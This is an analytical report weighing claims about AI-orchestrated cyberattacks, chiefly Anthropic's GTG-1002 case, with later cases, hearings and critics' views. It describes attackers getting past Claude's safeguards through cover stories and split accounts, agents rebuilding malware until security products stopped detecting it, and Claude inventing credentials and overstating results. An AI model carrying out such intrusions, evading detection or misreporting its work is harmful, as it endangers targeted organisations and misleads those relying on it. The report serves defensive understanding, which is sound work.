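| PROMPTFLUX | Google Threat Intelligence Group | Malware samples | Meant to rewrite the malware | Built and tested it | Unable to breach a victim |
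| LAMEHUG (PROMPTSTEAL) | CERT-UA, Google Threat Intelligence Group | Emails and malware | Turned fixed requests into commands | Chose targets and wrote the requests | Attacks on Ukrainian government bodies; losses not stated |
| PromptLock | ESET, Raz and colleagues | Uploaded files; the authors' paper | Ran the attack once on the machine | Built and launched it | Laboratory test; no victims |
| GTG-2002 | Anthropic | Use of Claude Code | Helped break in; sorted data, proposed ransoms | Set methods and goals; share of decisions unclear | At least 17 organisations potentially affected; payments not reported |

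## The view that a threshold was crossed

Anthropic called the GTG-1002 campaign "a fundamental shift" in how advanced attackers use AI. The Republican leaders of the House homeland security committee and several policy analysts agree. OpenAI judged that its models had made the hackers it caught in 2025 faster but had not given them new abilities.

Those who hold this view argue that a state group trusted a commercial model to attack real targets, and that the model let one person do the work of about ten. They regard the ability to attack so many targets at once as new, even though each technique was old. They also expect other attackers to copy the setup with models that keep improving. Logan Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the campaign was "one data point on a trendline".

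Parts of this argument are older than Anthropic's report. A month earlier, the security specialists Adkins, Evron and Schneier wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that AI agents could already link the parts of an attack and hack "at computer speeds and scale". Their examples included an AI company that had reported more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months and a US government contest in which AI systems found 54 in four hours of computing. Anthropic's report added a state's espionage campaign to these examples.

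### A state group and a commercial model

Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Committee on Homeland Security, said in a statement accompanying Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) that the attack was the first time a foreign adversary had used a commercial AI system for "nearly an entire cyber operation". In its letter to Anthropic (2025), the committee stressed that the attackers had done this with a product on general sale, even though its maker had strong safeguards and responded quickly.

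State groups had used AI models before. Russia's APT28 had put one in its malware by July 2025, and the Chinese-speaking group that attacked Vietnam had consulted Claude for months. Any claim to a first therefore has to be narrower than Garbarino's supporters might like. *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks*, published in November 2025 by the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy), more carefully described the campaign as apparently the first publicly known case of AI systems autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended targets outside a laboratory. Until then, researchers had demonstrated such attacks only on practice networks, and recent tests of leading models had found limited ability to attack autonomously. IAPS added that outsiders did not know what the operation had achieved. It presumably inferred that the targets were well defended from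 the kinds of organisation involved, since Anthropic had not named them.

Others went further. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, wrote that GTG-1002 had "settled a question that had been theoretical" and that the language model was now the attacker, under human supervision. At the December hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen described attacks with "little to no human interaction". A headline on the committee's website, above *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), called the operation "partially autonomous". That description fits Anthropic's account of four to six human decisions per attack much better.

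It is also unclear why Chinese spies would choose Claude. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it would make more sense for a Chinese state group to build its own tool, which no American company could monitor, and suggested that the hackers had wanted attention. Graham argued that Claude appealed to them because American limits on exports of advanced chips to China had kept Chinese models behind. He was asking Congress to keep those limits, but his explanation fits the group's behaviour better than Saade's. The attackers hid their traffic and split the work over many accounts, which they would have been unlikely to do if they had wanted attention.

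### One operator and the work of ten

The number of skilled people has traditionally limited how much a spy agency or a criminal gang can do. Klein, who like Graham estimated that the same work would take a team of about ten people, told CyberScoop that the operator was able to "scale themselves fairly dramatically". At the hearing, Representative Dale Strong concluded that adversaries can now expand their operations without hiring more people. IAPS said that humans had moved from being operators to being supervisors.

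Anthropic has not published how it arrived at ten, but the two timed examples in its report make the figure plausible. In both, the operator spent at most about ten minutes for each hour of Claude's work, so one person could have overseen six or more such tasks at once. The examples leave out the time it took to build the framework, and they may leave out some of the time operators spent checking Claude's false claims.

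The work of building the framework counts against the ten-person figure for a first campaign, but much less for later ones, because a group can reuse the framework against any number of targets. If somebody else publishes a framework, the group may not have to build one at all.

### Scale with familiar techniques

Graham conceded that GTG-1002 had used no fundamentally new techniques. Those who see a threshold reply that doing old things at this speed is itself a new capability. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun*, published in January 2026, argued that what was new was the pace, which no human team could match. It also pointed out that China has many state-affiliated hacking groups that run much like businesses. They attack a wide range of organisations and sell what they steal to government and commercial customers, so a tool that raises the number of attacks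 per employee suits them very well.

Scanners let attackers work at scale long before AI agents did. But once an attacker was inside a network, somebody had to read what each machine returned, decide where to go next and sort through the stolen files. IAPS noted that human operators can spend hours or days on such steps, and that some stages hold up a whole campaign. According to Anthropic, Claude did this work in several networks at once. If that is right, automation had reached the part of an intrusion that used to need a person's continuous attention, which is the best reason to call this a change in kind.

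How much an attacker gains depends on what the attacker wants. In *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, Uren (2025) argued that ransomware gangs and groups that steal intellectual property opportunistically can tolerate an assistant that sometimes ruins a promising break-in, because they have plenty of other targets, while an intelligence service trying to reach one heavily guarded person cannot. He therefore expected China and North Korea to adopt the method sooner than Western agencies. He also thought the campaign looked more like a research project on using AI for espionage than a regular intelligence operation.

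Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor who once led security at Mozilla, gave the hearing figures from Verizon's 2025 breach report. Organisations had fully fixed only about 54 percent of the known flaws in their edge devices, and the median fix took 32 days. Attackers can begin exploiting the flaws on CISA's most-abused list in a median of five days. That gap existed without AI, but Coates argued that more attackers will now be able to use it, and that hospitals, schools and small businesses will face the kind of attack once reserved for critical infrastructure. Garbarino concluded that human response times alone won't be enough.

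GTG-1002 is weak evidence for the value of scale because most of its roughly 30 attempts failed. IAPS also cautioned that the AI helped the attackers exploit existing gaps, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, and did not make strong security controls obsolete. The campaign is better evidence of how many networks one group can attack than of which networks it can get into.

### Copying the setup, with better models

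Because GTG-1002 relied mostly on free tools, Anthropic concluded that its techniques "will proliferate". Brecheen told the hearing that "the proof of concept is there" and that attackers would find other routes to the technology if American companies blocked them. Just Security named Russian criminals, North Korean cryptocurrency thieves and Iranian hackers as likely imitators and supposed that many of them were already at work, though it offered no cases. It also warned that Anthropic could stop the campaign only because the attackers used a model on the company's own systems. No such company monitors attackers who run a downloaded model themselves.

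The claim that models keep improving has the best support from outside Anthropic. Anthropic's web announcement reported that models' hacking abilities had doubled in six months in its own evaluations. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found something similar. Over eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it, though none had finished it. By March 2026, a full attempt cost about £65.

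*Autonomous Cyber Operations and Europe's Governance Gap*, by Csernatoni and Pawlak, reports the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated intrusion. Mythos Preview struggled against a hardened network with active defenders. By July 2026, the strongest closed models were completing a 32-step corporate network test, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, in six or seven out of ten attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did so in one out of ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less help from them. Woodward and Rogoyski, who report these results, call GTG-1002 "a qualitative change", but note that the attacks seen so far have exploited familiar weaknesses.

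### Anthropic's test of its own forecast

The forecast that the method would spread is the most useful part of the argument because it could turn out to be wrong. In September 2026, Anthropic claimed that the method had spread to every class of attacker, basing the claim on cases from December 2025 to August 2026.

The most elaborate case is GTG-20006, a Russian-speaking espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group. It targeted more than 20 organisations, including some it had only scouted or planned to attack. Most of the targets were government, military, diplomatic or defence bodies, many of them in Ukraine. The group stole the mailboxes of at least two drone component makers and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority.

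GTG-20006's main innovation was using AI agents to keep its malware undetected. Security firms normally hold attackers back by learning to recognise their tools, which forces the attackers to spend time writing new ones. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products had begun to detect its malware. If they had, the agents rebuilt and retested it until nothing detected it, then placed the new version on servers ready for use. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the agents' instructions and choose targets. Anthropic argues that this shifts the burden back to defenders, "at least in theory", but gave no figures for how long the rebuilt malware went undetected.

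The GTG-20006 case is weak evidence of whether less capable groups can do the same, since Midnight Blizzard was formidable without AI. Better evidence comes from the criminals Anthropic suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One of them used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same attacker copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies' accounts, in about 34 hours. Anthropic wrote that "AI agents performed nearly all of the work."

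A single French-speaking hacktivist targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe and breached at least 14. That is a far higher success rate than GTG-1002's, but these were probably easier targets than large technology companies, and Anthropic could not observe what the hacktivist would have achieved without Claude. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had agents examine the software of network devices around the clock. In one month, one of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker.

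Two of Anthropic's own findings weaken its case. None of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders. Several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step, so the degree of autonomy is a poor guide to the harm done. People also still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

The larger problem is that Anthropic made the forecast, collected the data and picked the cases. It published some indicators of compromise this time, but its most notable cases can show only that criminals and lone activists use the method, not how many do. Lateral movement was rare among the banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. The cases also don't show that these groups learned from GTG-1002. Several used public frameworks such as PentAGI, and might have done so even if Anthropic had never published its report.

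### Cases that others reported

The security firm CrowdStrike counted 89 percent more attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 than in 2024, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The figure is weak evidence for the forecast, because most of that period came before the forecast and the label covers attackers who used AI in any way. CSIS attributes the problem to AI making existing methods faster, cheaper and more accessible, and considers the focus on autonomous attacks misplaced.

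CyberStrikeAI is closer to what Anthropic predicted. The toolkit, which appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2025, lets an AI model direct more than 100 hacking tools, much as GTG-1002's framework did. SC Media's *AI didn't reinvent hacking, but tools like CyberStrikeAI sure changed it* reported that attackers were running it against live systems within weeks, and that researchers had since detected it in a successful attack. Attackers no longer had to build the part that Klein found hardest. The column nonetheless described the change as one of speed and denied that this was a new kind of attack.

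Microsoft's researchers directly observed part of GTG-20006's activity. Since early May 2026, Microsoft (2026) had watched a branch of Midnight Blizzard tamper with hotel guest Wi-Fi around the world. Anthropic describes the same scheme, which steered guests who connected towards malware, and notes that Microsoft calls it CaptiveCrunch. CyberInsider's *Microsoft links hotel Wi-Fi hacks to Russian Midnight Blizzard hackers* adds that Microsoft had observed AI-assisted operations as early as February. Microsoft's observations corroborate the campaign, the culprit and some use of AI, though "AI-assisted" is a much weaker description than Anthropic's.

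Google offers the most independent support, because its analysts draw partly on Mandiant's investigations inside victims' networks. In February 2026 it was still describing gains in productivity, but in May Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote of attackers' "industrial-scale application" of AI models. CyberInsider reported that in September Google described a criminal who had used a group of cooperating agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. The attacker was a profit-seeking criminal rather than a state, as the forecast required, and the finding did not depend on Anthropic's records. Google was more restrained than Anthropic about how far the practice had spread. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns cyber attackers are moving to agentic AI*, wrote that Google saw advanced adversaries "starting to incorporate" agents into their operations. In the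 same month, Anthropic reported that every class of attacker it had investigated was using them.

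## The view that AI only sped up known methods

Many security specialists accept that GTG-1002 attacked real organisations with Claude's help but deny that this was a turning point. In their view, the model sped up what attackers were already doing with free software, and nobody has shown that it got them into a network they could not have entered without it.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. In a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop, he called their techniques "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections", meaning that security products can already recognise them. At the December hearing, Royal Hansen, a Google vice president for security, similarly described the automation as largely "using commodity tools that we already have", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security transcript. He argued that defenders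 could use the same tools to find and fix flaws.

Anthropic's description of the attackers' setup supports this view. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude Code ran on Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with hacking tools installed.

The break-in that Anthropic has described in most detail was conventional too. Claude found a server-side request forgery flaw, which penetration testers routinely look for. Such a flaw lets outsiders make a public web server pass requests to machines they cannot reach directly. Claude used it to send commands into the victim's internal cloud systems, collected keys and access tokens there, and used those to move further in.

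Still, a detection protects only the organisations that run it and act on its alerts. GTG-1002 got into a handful of networks and, once inside, logged in with genuine credentials, which are harder to flag than malware. Beaumont gives defenders good reason not to buy a new kind of product, but little assurance that their existing products would have stopped the attack.

### Comparison with older tools

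Researchers quoted by the technology news site Ars Technica compared AI to Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits. Its users can pick an exploit from a list, enter the target's address and run it, instead of having to find or write exploit code and adapt it to the target. Attackers and penetration testers have used Metasploit for more than twenty years, and the researchers argued that it was useful to them without making attacks much more severe.

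A popular tool can also lose its advantage. Cobalt Strike is a commercial toolkit for penetration testers that criminals have long used to control the machines they break into. According to the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon, attackers seem to be relying on Cobalt Strike less as defenders get better at detecting it. They are turning to the remote-access software that legitimate staff use.

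Seun Ajao, who teaches data science at Manchester Metropolitan University, said in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that state groups had their own automation before AI agents arrived. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told the same reporter that "similar efficiencies could be achieved with existing frameworks and scripting".

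Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, disagreed. He told Live Science that the attacks themselves were "trivial and not scary" but that he was alarmed by how far the AI had coordinated them. He compared the campaign to a "hello world" program, a few lines of code that beginners write to check that a system works. In his view, people who dismiss the campaign for its simple methods overlook what it demonstrated.

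The Metasploit comparison works best for the initial break-in. Metasploit runs the exploit its user has chosen, but it doesn't examine an unfamiliar network and decide what to try next. According to Guru and colleagues, Claude adapted to unexpected infrastructure, such as the system one victim used to sign its software packages. An ordinary script could have handled that system only if its author had anticipated it. Scripts could therefore match Claude's speed at scanning, but probably not inside a network.

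The claim that Metasploit did not make attacks much worse is a judgement, because nobody can observe how the past two decades would have gone without it. The same problem affects every estimate of what Claude added.

### The success rate and the missing baseline

Toby Murray, a computer-security researcher at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that few of the attacks succeeded. If "a handful" means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17 percent of its roughly 30 targets. Jacob Klein put the number at as many as four, which would be at most 13 percent.

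A rate of 13 percent does not by itself show whether Claude helped or hindered the group. That would require comparing it with the rate at which the same group would have broken into the same targets without AI. Graham's own definition of uplift, in his statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, requires this comparison. Anthropic published no figure for the group's success without AI and may not have one, since it saw only what the group did with Claude.

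Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted by CyberScoop that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI" and which could have been done with standard tools. She also wanted to know how often people had to intervene and how reliable Claude's results were. Examining each stage is more useful than looking at the overall success rate, because AI's contribution probably differed by stage. Standard tools had long automated reconnaissance but not the sorting of stolen files.

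Outsiders cannot easily get a baseline success rate from other sources. Verizon collected more than 31,000 security incidents for its 2026 report, including more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, but it counts an event as an incident only if it compromised a system or its data. If a group tried to break into 30 companies and succeeded at four, Verizon's data would include at most those four intrusions and none of the 26 failures.

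The number of break-ins depends on both the number of targets and the success rate, so a group that attacks more organisations can break into more of them even if it fails more often. The table shows the success rate GTG-1002 would have needed to achieve four break-ins without Claude, which depends on how many organisations the same staff could have attacked in the same time.

| Organisations attacked without Claude | Success rate needed for four break-ins |
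|---|---|
| 30 | 13 percent |
| 15 | 27 percent |
| 8 | 50 percent |
| 3 | Impossible |

The bottom row follows from Anthropic's estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of ten people. If so, the same staff could have attacked only about three organisations without it, and would have had fewer than four successes even if every attack had worked. Mitrokotsa's view implies a row nearer the top, because the group could have automated much of the work with scripts. Anthropic's estimate does not establish which row is right, because the company never explained whether its hypothetical team of ten had good scripts.

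A Chinese state agency could presumably have hired ten people instead of using AI, so the software might have saved it nine salaries. A lone criminal could not have assembled such a team, so the same software would give that person something closer to a new ability.

The success rate is also too uncertain to support most comparisons. If the attempts were independent, four successes in 30 would be compatible with an underlying rate from about 4 to 31 percent. Anthropic was banning accounts during its ten-day investigation, so some failures may have been attacks the group had no time to finish. Anthropic did not separate those from attacks that the targets' defences stopped.

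Researchers can compare people and AI fairly when they control the conditions. Michael Coates told the House Committee on Homeland Security about a Stanford study in which an AI agent and ten professional testers looked for flaws in a live network. The agent outperformed nine of the ten, and 82 percent of the flaws it reported were real. The GTG-1002 case lacks such a baseline. However, looking for flaws is only an early part of an intrusion, so the study shows little about how well an agent steals secrets from an organisation that is trying to keep it out.

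### Whether speed and scale are enough

The two sides largely agree about technique, and Coates, like Graham, thought something else had changed. He told the House Committee on Homeland Security that AI is "collapsing the time, cost, and skill" an attack requires without creating new types of threat. He called the orchestration a meaningful shift even if the methods were familiar.

Cisco researcher Tiffany Saade accepted that tools like Claude make attackers faster and let them attack more targets. But she questioned, in comments to CyberScoop, whether that was "enough" to make hackers choose language models over other kinds of automation, given the models' limitations. Unlike a script, Claude can invent credentials, and it sends a record of every command to an American company that may ban the user. A group with good scripts and patient staff might reasonably keep using those scripts.

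Anthropic's September 2026 cases show that some attackers found the trade-off worthwhile. The cases cannot show how many others tried an agent, found it unreliable and went back to their old tools, because people who stop using Claude don't appear in Anthropic's later investigations.

The advantage attackers gain from speed also depends on how quickly defenders respond, and defenders have been getting slower. According to Verizon, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. Exploiting flaws became the most common way into a network, accounting for 31 percent of breaches, while stolen credentials fell to 13 percent.

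Verizon did not attribute these changes to AI. The typical organisation had 50 percent more of these flaws to fix than a year earlier, which probably explains much of the delay. But an attacker who can exploit a flaw within hours has a large advantage when the victim takes six weeks to repair it. Faster attacks may therefore be a large change even if they use only known methods.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

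The best evidence that attackers use AI mainly for known methods is Anthropic's own study of 832 banned accounts, by Guru and colleagues. They included only banned accounts with enough detail to classify, so the sample may over-represent users who left long records. The team summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summaries and matched them to ATT&CK.

This produced 13,873 observations, which covered all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Every observation fitted an existing ATT&CK category. The median user sought Claude's help with 16 techniques, most of them for preparing an attack or hiding it. The table shows the share of accounts that used Claude for some of the main purposes.

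| Purpose | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences by any method | 84.4 percent |
| Writing malware | 67.3 percent |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7 percent |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9 percent |
| Disabling or tampering with security software | 54.9 percent |
| Hiding malicious code inside a legitimate program as it runs | 30.3 percent |
| Lateral movement | 6.5 percent |

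These shares do not show how often Claude carried out a technique itself. Verizon analysed an earlier version of the data, covering 793 accounts, and said the observations mix users who asked for code with users who had the model do the work. A request for a program that copies files from a computer could therefore fall in the same category as an agent copying files from a victim.

Verizon also measured how common the techniques already were by counting, for each technique in Anthropic's data, the malware and hacking tools that MITRE lists as using it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one listed program or none. The most familiar requests were for basic jobs such as disguising files, which dozens of existing programs do.

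Phishing made up 44 percent of the entry methods the banned users had sought help with, but its share of actual breaches had barely changed in several years. Verizon suggested that AI may help less experienced groups write better English without getting more people to fall for their emails.

The comparison is limited because phishing's share can stay level while the number of successful attacks rises, and because Verizon's breach data stop at the end of October 2025 and leave out fraud against individuals. But most other evidence about AI-enabled attacks concerns what attackers asked for or built, while this comparison tested for an effect on the results and found none.

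Verizon concluded that AI's main effect for now is to automate and scale techniques that defenders already know how to detect. Defenders therefore need to keep up with faster attacks but do not need to reinvent their defences. The analysts added that AI was changing so quickly that this assessment might be out of date by the time they published it.

The perfect fit with ATT&CK is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers sorted activity into the catalogue's categories and so could not count behaviour that the catalogue leaves out. Verizon's analysts acknowledged the same limit in their own measure, in which "rare" means uncommon among the listed techniques, so it cannot identify new ones.

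Guru and colleagues argue that the catalogue leaves out what matters most, an AI that runs an attack from one stage to the next. Anthropic is discussing with MITRE how to record this behaviour and wants new categories that cut across the existing ones.

The point about the gap in the ATT&CK catalogue is fair, but the gap does not prove that attackers have a new capability. ATT&CK describes what attackers do, regardless of who or what decides the order. A well-run human team that linked the same stages would not get a special entry either. The case for adding one is strongest if defenders can see a difference in their own networks, such as an AI-run attack moving from break-in to theft too quickly for staff to respond. The study did not measure whether defenders can see such a difference.

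Anthropic's risk scores also cannot settle whether AI only sped up known methods. The company devised the scoring system, so GTG-1002's maximum score reflects its own judgement that the campaign was dangerous, not independent confirmation. In a note on the formula, Guru and colleagues explain that a user who develops working malware scores points even when no victim is known. The scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

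In the study, the share of users rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. The researchers linked the rise to more users seeking help with work inside networks. For example, requests related to finding accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 percent, while those related to phishing fell by 8.6 percent. The researchers acknowledged that better detection may have contributed. Nearly all of the shift was from low risk to medium, since Verizon reported that fewer than 1 percent of the 793 users it studied were rated high or critical. Campaigns like GTG-1002 were therefore very unusual even among users Anthropic had banned for hacking.

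The study's findings about skill are harder to reconcile with the view that little has changed. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues wrote that five years ago, using 16 techniques might have suggested a well-resourced, mature operation. Verizon, though sceptical, agreed that AI lets less sophisticated attackers use methods that were once beyond them.

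If that is right, AI could change who carries out attacks without adding any techniques to the catalogue. But Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and tool use, and a user can ask for help with 16 techniques without being able to make them work together. Anthropic did not report how many of the 832 users broke into a system.

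## The view that the claims were unproved and served the company

The specialists who saw only faster versions of old methods mostly accepted Anthropic's account. Other critics distrusted it, arguing that Anthropic gained from the story, that similar claims had collapsed before, and that parts of this one were hard to believe. They complained that readers had to take the company's word for the attacks, since its report contained no indicators of compromise. Few said outright that Anthropic had made the attacks up.

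### What Anthropic stood to gain

On the day Anthropic published its report, Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, called on social media for AI regulation to become a national priority. "This is going to destroy us—sooner than we think", he wrote, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reports that LeCun also accused these people of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would wipe out open-source models.

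Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it oversees, but LeCun used the term to mean that leading developers wanted rules their competitors could not meet. He did not explain how a report on espionage would produce such rules, but it could lead to a law requiring developers to monitor their users for hacking. Developers cannot monitor models that people have downloaded, so such a law could make open release impossible.

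In October 2025, before the report was published, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to the newsletter article *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*. Sacks and LeCun were therefore applying a general suspicion of the company to the new report. LeCun's two-sentence reply to Murphy identified no error in it.

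Jones (2025), in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic's marketing*, saw a commercial motive. In AI marketing, she wrote, "the more apocalyptic the better". She argued that the hackers' choice of Claude over a Chinese model such as DeepSeek advertised Anthropic's lead, and that the company's earlier unflattering disclosures had improved its reputation for openness. A security consultant quoted by the technology news site The Stack rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". Anthropic also used the report to urge security teams to adopt AI, which it sells.

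Jones acknowledged contrary research, which found that scandals tend to put customers off and that vague or repeated disclosures can make them suspicious. If publishing was marketing, it was therefore risky.

Anthropic's defenders can point to its admissions that attackers had evaded its safeguards and that Claude had frequently overstated its results, including by inventing credentials. The first is weak evidence of good faith, because Anthropic could not have reported the misuse without conceding that its safeguards had failed. The second is stronger evidence, because Anthropic could have left out the invented credentials, and including them weakened both its sales pitch and its warning.

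LeCun had interests too, since Meta had released open models, although The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted that he was reportedly about to leave the company. Having an interest does not refute either his accusation or Anthropic's report, but it is a reason to want corroboration before relying on someone's word, and outsiders had very little corroboration for GTG-1002.

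### Earlier claims that failed

The critics' best example from Anthropic's past is from March 2024, when Jason Clinton, then the company's chief information security officer, wrote that its new model, Claude Opus, had found a complex software flaw after "trivial prompting". Google's security researchers described the flaw publicly only after Anthropic had finished collecting the model's training data, so Opus could not have memorised the answer.

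Sean Heelan, who has an Oxford doctorate in generating exploits automatically, gave Opus the two source files needed to spot the flaw. Opus missed it and instead reported that a safeguard was missing, although the code already had it. Clinton answered that the model found the flaw about half the time. Heelan replied that Opus had not found it even in the conversation Clinton had shared, and that its proposed repair was also wrong. Three days after his first post, Clinton said he had written for "a broad, non-expert audience", according to The Stack's *Anthropic's CISO drinks the AI Kool-Aid, sees it spill on his face*.

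The episode is relevant to GTG-1002 in two ways. First, Heelan could expose the mistake quickly because anyone could give Opus the same files, whereas nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the espionage campaign. Second, Clinton had believed a plausible but false answer from his own company's model, and Anthropic's investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the GTG-1002 data. They evidently checked at least some of what Claude had told the attackers, since they found that some of its credentials did not work. But the web announcement had greatly exaggerated the speed of Claude's requests, and its correction gave critics another example of an error that made the story more dramatic.

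Clinton's 2024 claim was wrong when made but had become true by 2026. That February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had found about 500 unknown flaws in open-source software. Claude found a flaw in one program by reading the history of code changes after standard methods had found nothing, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026). This time Anthropic checked every flaw before reporting it, and concentrated on memory errors because they are relatively easy to confirm.

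Some readers still saw the announcement as an advert. Thomas Ptacek, a former vulnerability researcher quoted by Willison (2026), responded that the researchers he talked to "do not think this is a joke". The findings were real, but the announcement also served as an advert, since Anthropic began selling a code-security product based on the same abilities 15 days later, as VentureBeat reported.

Critics have misjudged Anthropic's claims as well. In April 2026 LeCun dismissed the alarm over Mythos Preview as "BS from self-delusion", according to NewsX. Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, suggested that the model might be little more than Opus 4.6 tuned for a few benchmarks, and argued for almost entirely discounting what AI companies claim about themselves. That rule would have protected readers from Clinton's mistake in 2024, but it would have misled them about Mythos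 Preview, which was the first model to finish the UK AI Security Institute's simulated intrusion.

Critics also accused organisations other than Anthropic of exaggerating AI's role in hacking. Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, that 80 percent of ransomware attacks were "AI-driven". Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells cybersecurity products. Kevin Beaumont, who also criticised the GTG-1002 report, called the findings almost complete nonsense, and the researcher Marcus Hutchins mocked the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. MIT took the paper off its website and promised a revised version, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

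Anthropic had no part in that paper, so it is not evidence against the company. But the paper shows that a respected institution can publish an inflated figure when a security vendor helps write the study, and that Beaumont's scepticism had been well founded before. Beaumont and Hutchins also had a 31-page paper to examine, whereas Anthropic published far less about how it reached its own figure of 80 to 90 percent.

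### Whether Claude would have done it

Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that Claude would have performed as described. He told Ars Technica, in comments that Common Dreams reprinted, that he refused to believe attackers could make the models "jump through hoops that nobody else can". He asked why the attackers got what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else got "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips", the last presumably meaning made-up answers.

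Part of this view rests on a misreading of Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent figure, which is Claude's share of the work, not its success rate. The attackers failed in most of their attempts, and they too had to deal with results that Claude invented.

An honest tester who describes the whole job openly may well meet more resistance than GTG-1002 did with its cover story, which would also explain the refusals. At the December hearing, Representative Magaziner suggested that any request to find one's own vulnerabilities should be flagged immediately. Such a rule would frustrate people like Tentler even more.

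Tentler was also comparing ordinary experience with an extreme case. It is not surprising that one group among Claude's many users got unusual results, especially after the work it had put into its framework.

His objection is stronger as a claim about what agents could do in September 2025. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that independent researchers at the time found that agents could not complete many-step tasks without human help. The much stronger results of 2026 came from later models, so they cannot show what Claude managed in 2025. But Anthropic did not claim that Claude had worked without help. It said that Claude worked for several hours at a time and that people reviewed the results in between. The dispute is about how much Claude could do in those hours.

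### Why Chinese spies would use an American model

The Stack quoted the security researcher known as The Grugq asking why Chinese hackers "have to use Anthropic" if China is doing so well in AI. Cisco's Tiffany Saade thought the group wanted to be seen. She told CyberScoop that it may have been sending Washington a message that Beijing's hackers can do exactly what Americans fear.

The attackers' efforts to hide count against her theory, as does the evidence that they passed their access to other teams for longer operations, which publicity would have put at risk. At the hearing, Representative Ogles proposed a variant in which China was watching how Anthropic detected the attack to do better next time. He offered no evidence, though any competent group would learn from being caught.

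A simpler explanation for Chinese hackers using Claude is that many people in China use it. Resellers there pass customers' requests to Anthropic through intermediaries that hide where they come from. Lawfare reports that students, professors, programmers and hobbyists buy access this way, at discounts of as much as 70 to 90 percent. Chinese AI companies apparently want Claude's output too, though they have models of their own. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US agencies accused several of them of using American models, including Claude, to improve their own since at least late 2024, according to Associated Press' *China hits back at US claims of malicious AI distillation* (2026). China rejected the accusation.

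### The evidence for Chinese involvement

Anthropic's November report gives no evidence for attributing the intrusions to a Chinese state-sponsored group. To make this point, the commentator Arnaud Bertrand gave the report to Claude and asked whether it contained any proof. Claude answered that it did not, and LeCun reposted the exchange. The answer was accurate, but it covered only what Anthropic had published.

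Klein and Logan Graham later described some of the evidence. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and that its targets fitted the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. He said the group mostly worked "9am to 6pm like a standard bureaucrat", took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday, and that there was more evidence he could not disclose. In a written statement to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Graham added that the operators kept Chinese lunch breaks, and cited technical evidence from the network they used to hide their connections to Claude.

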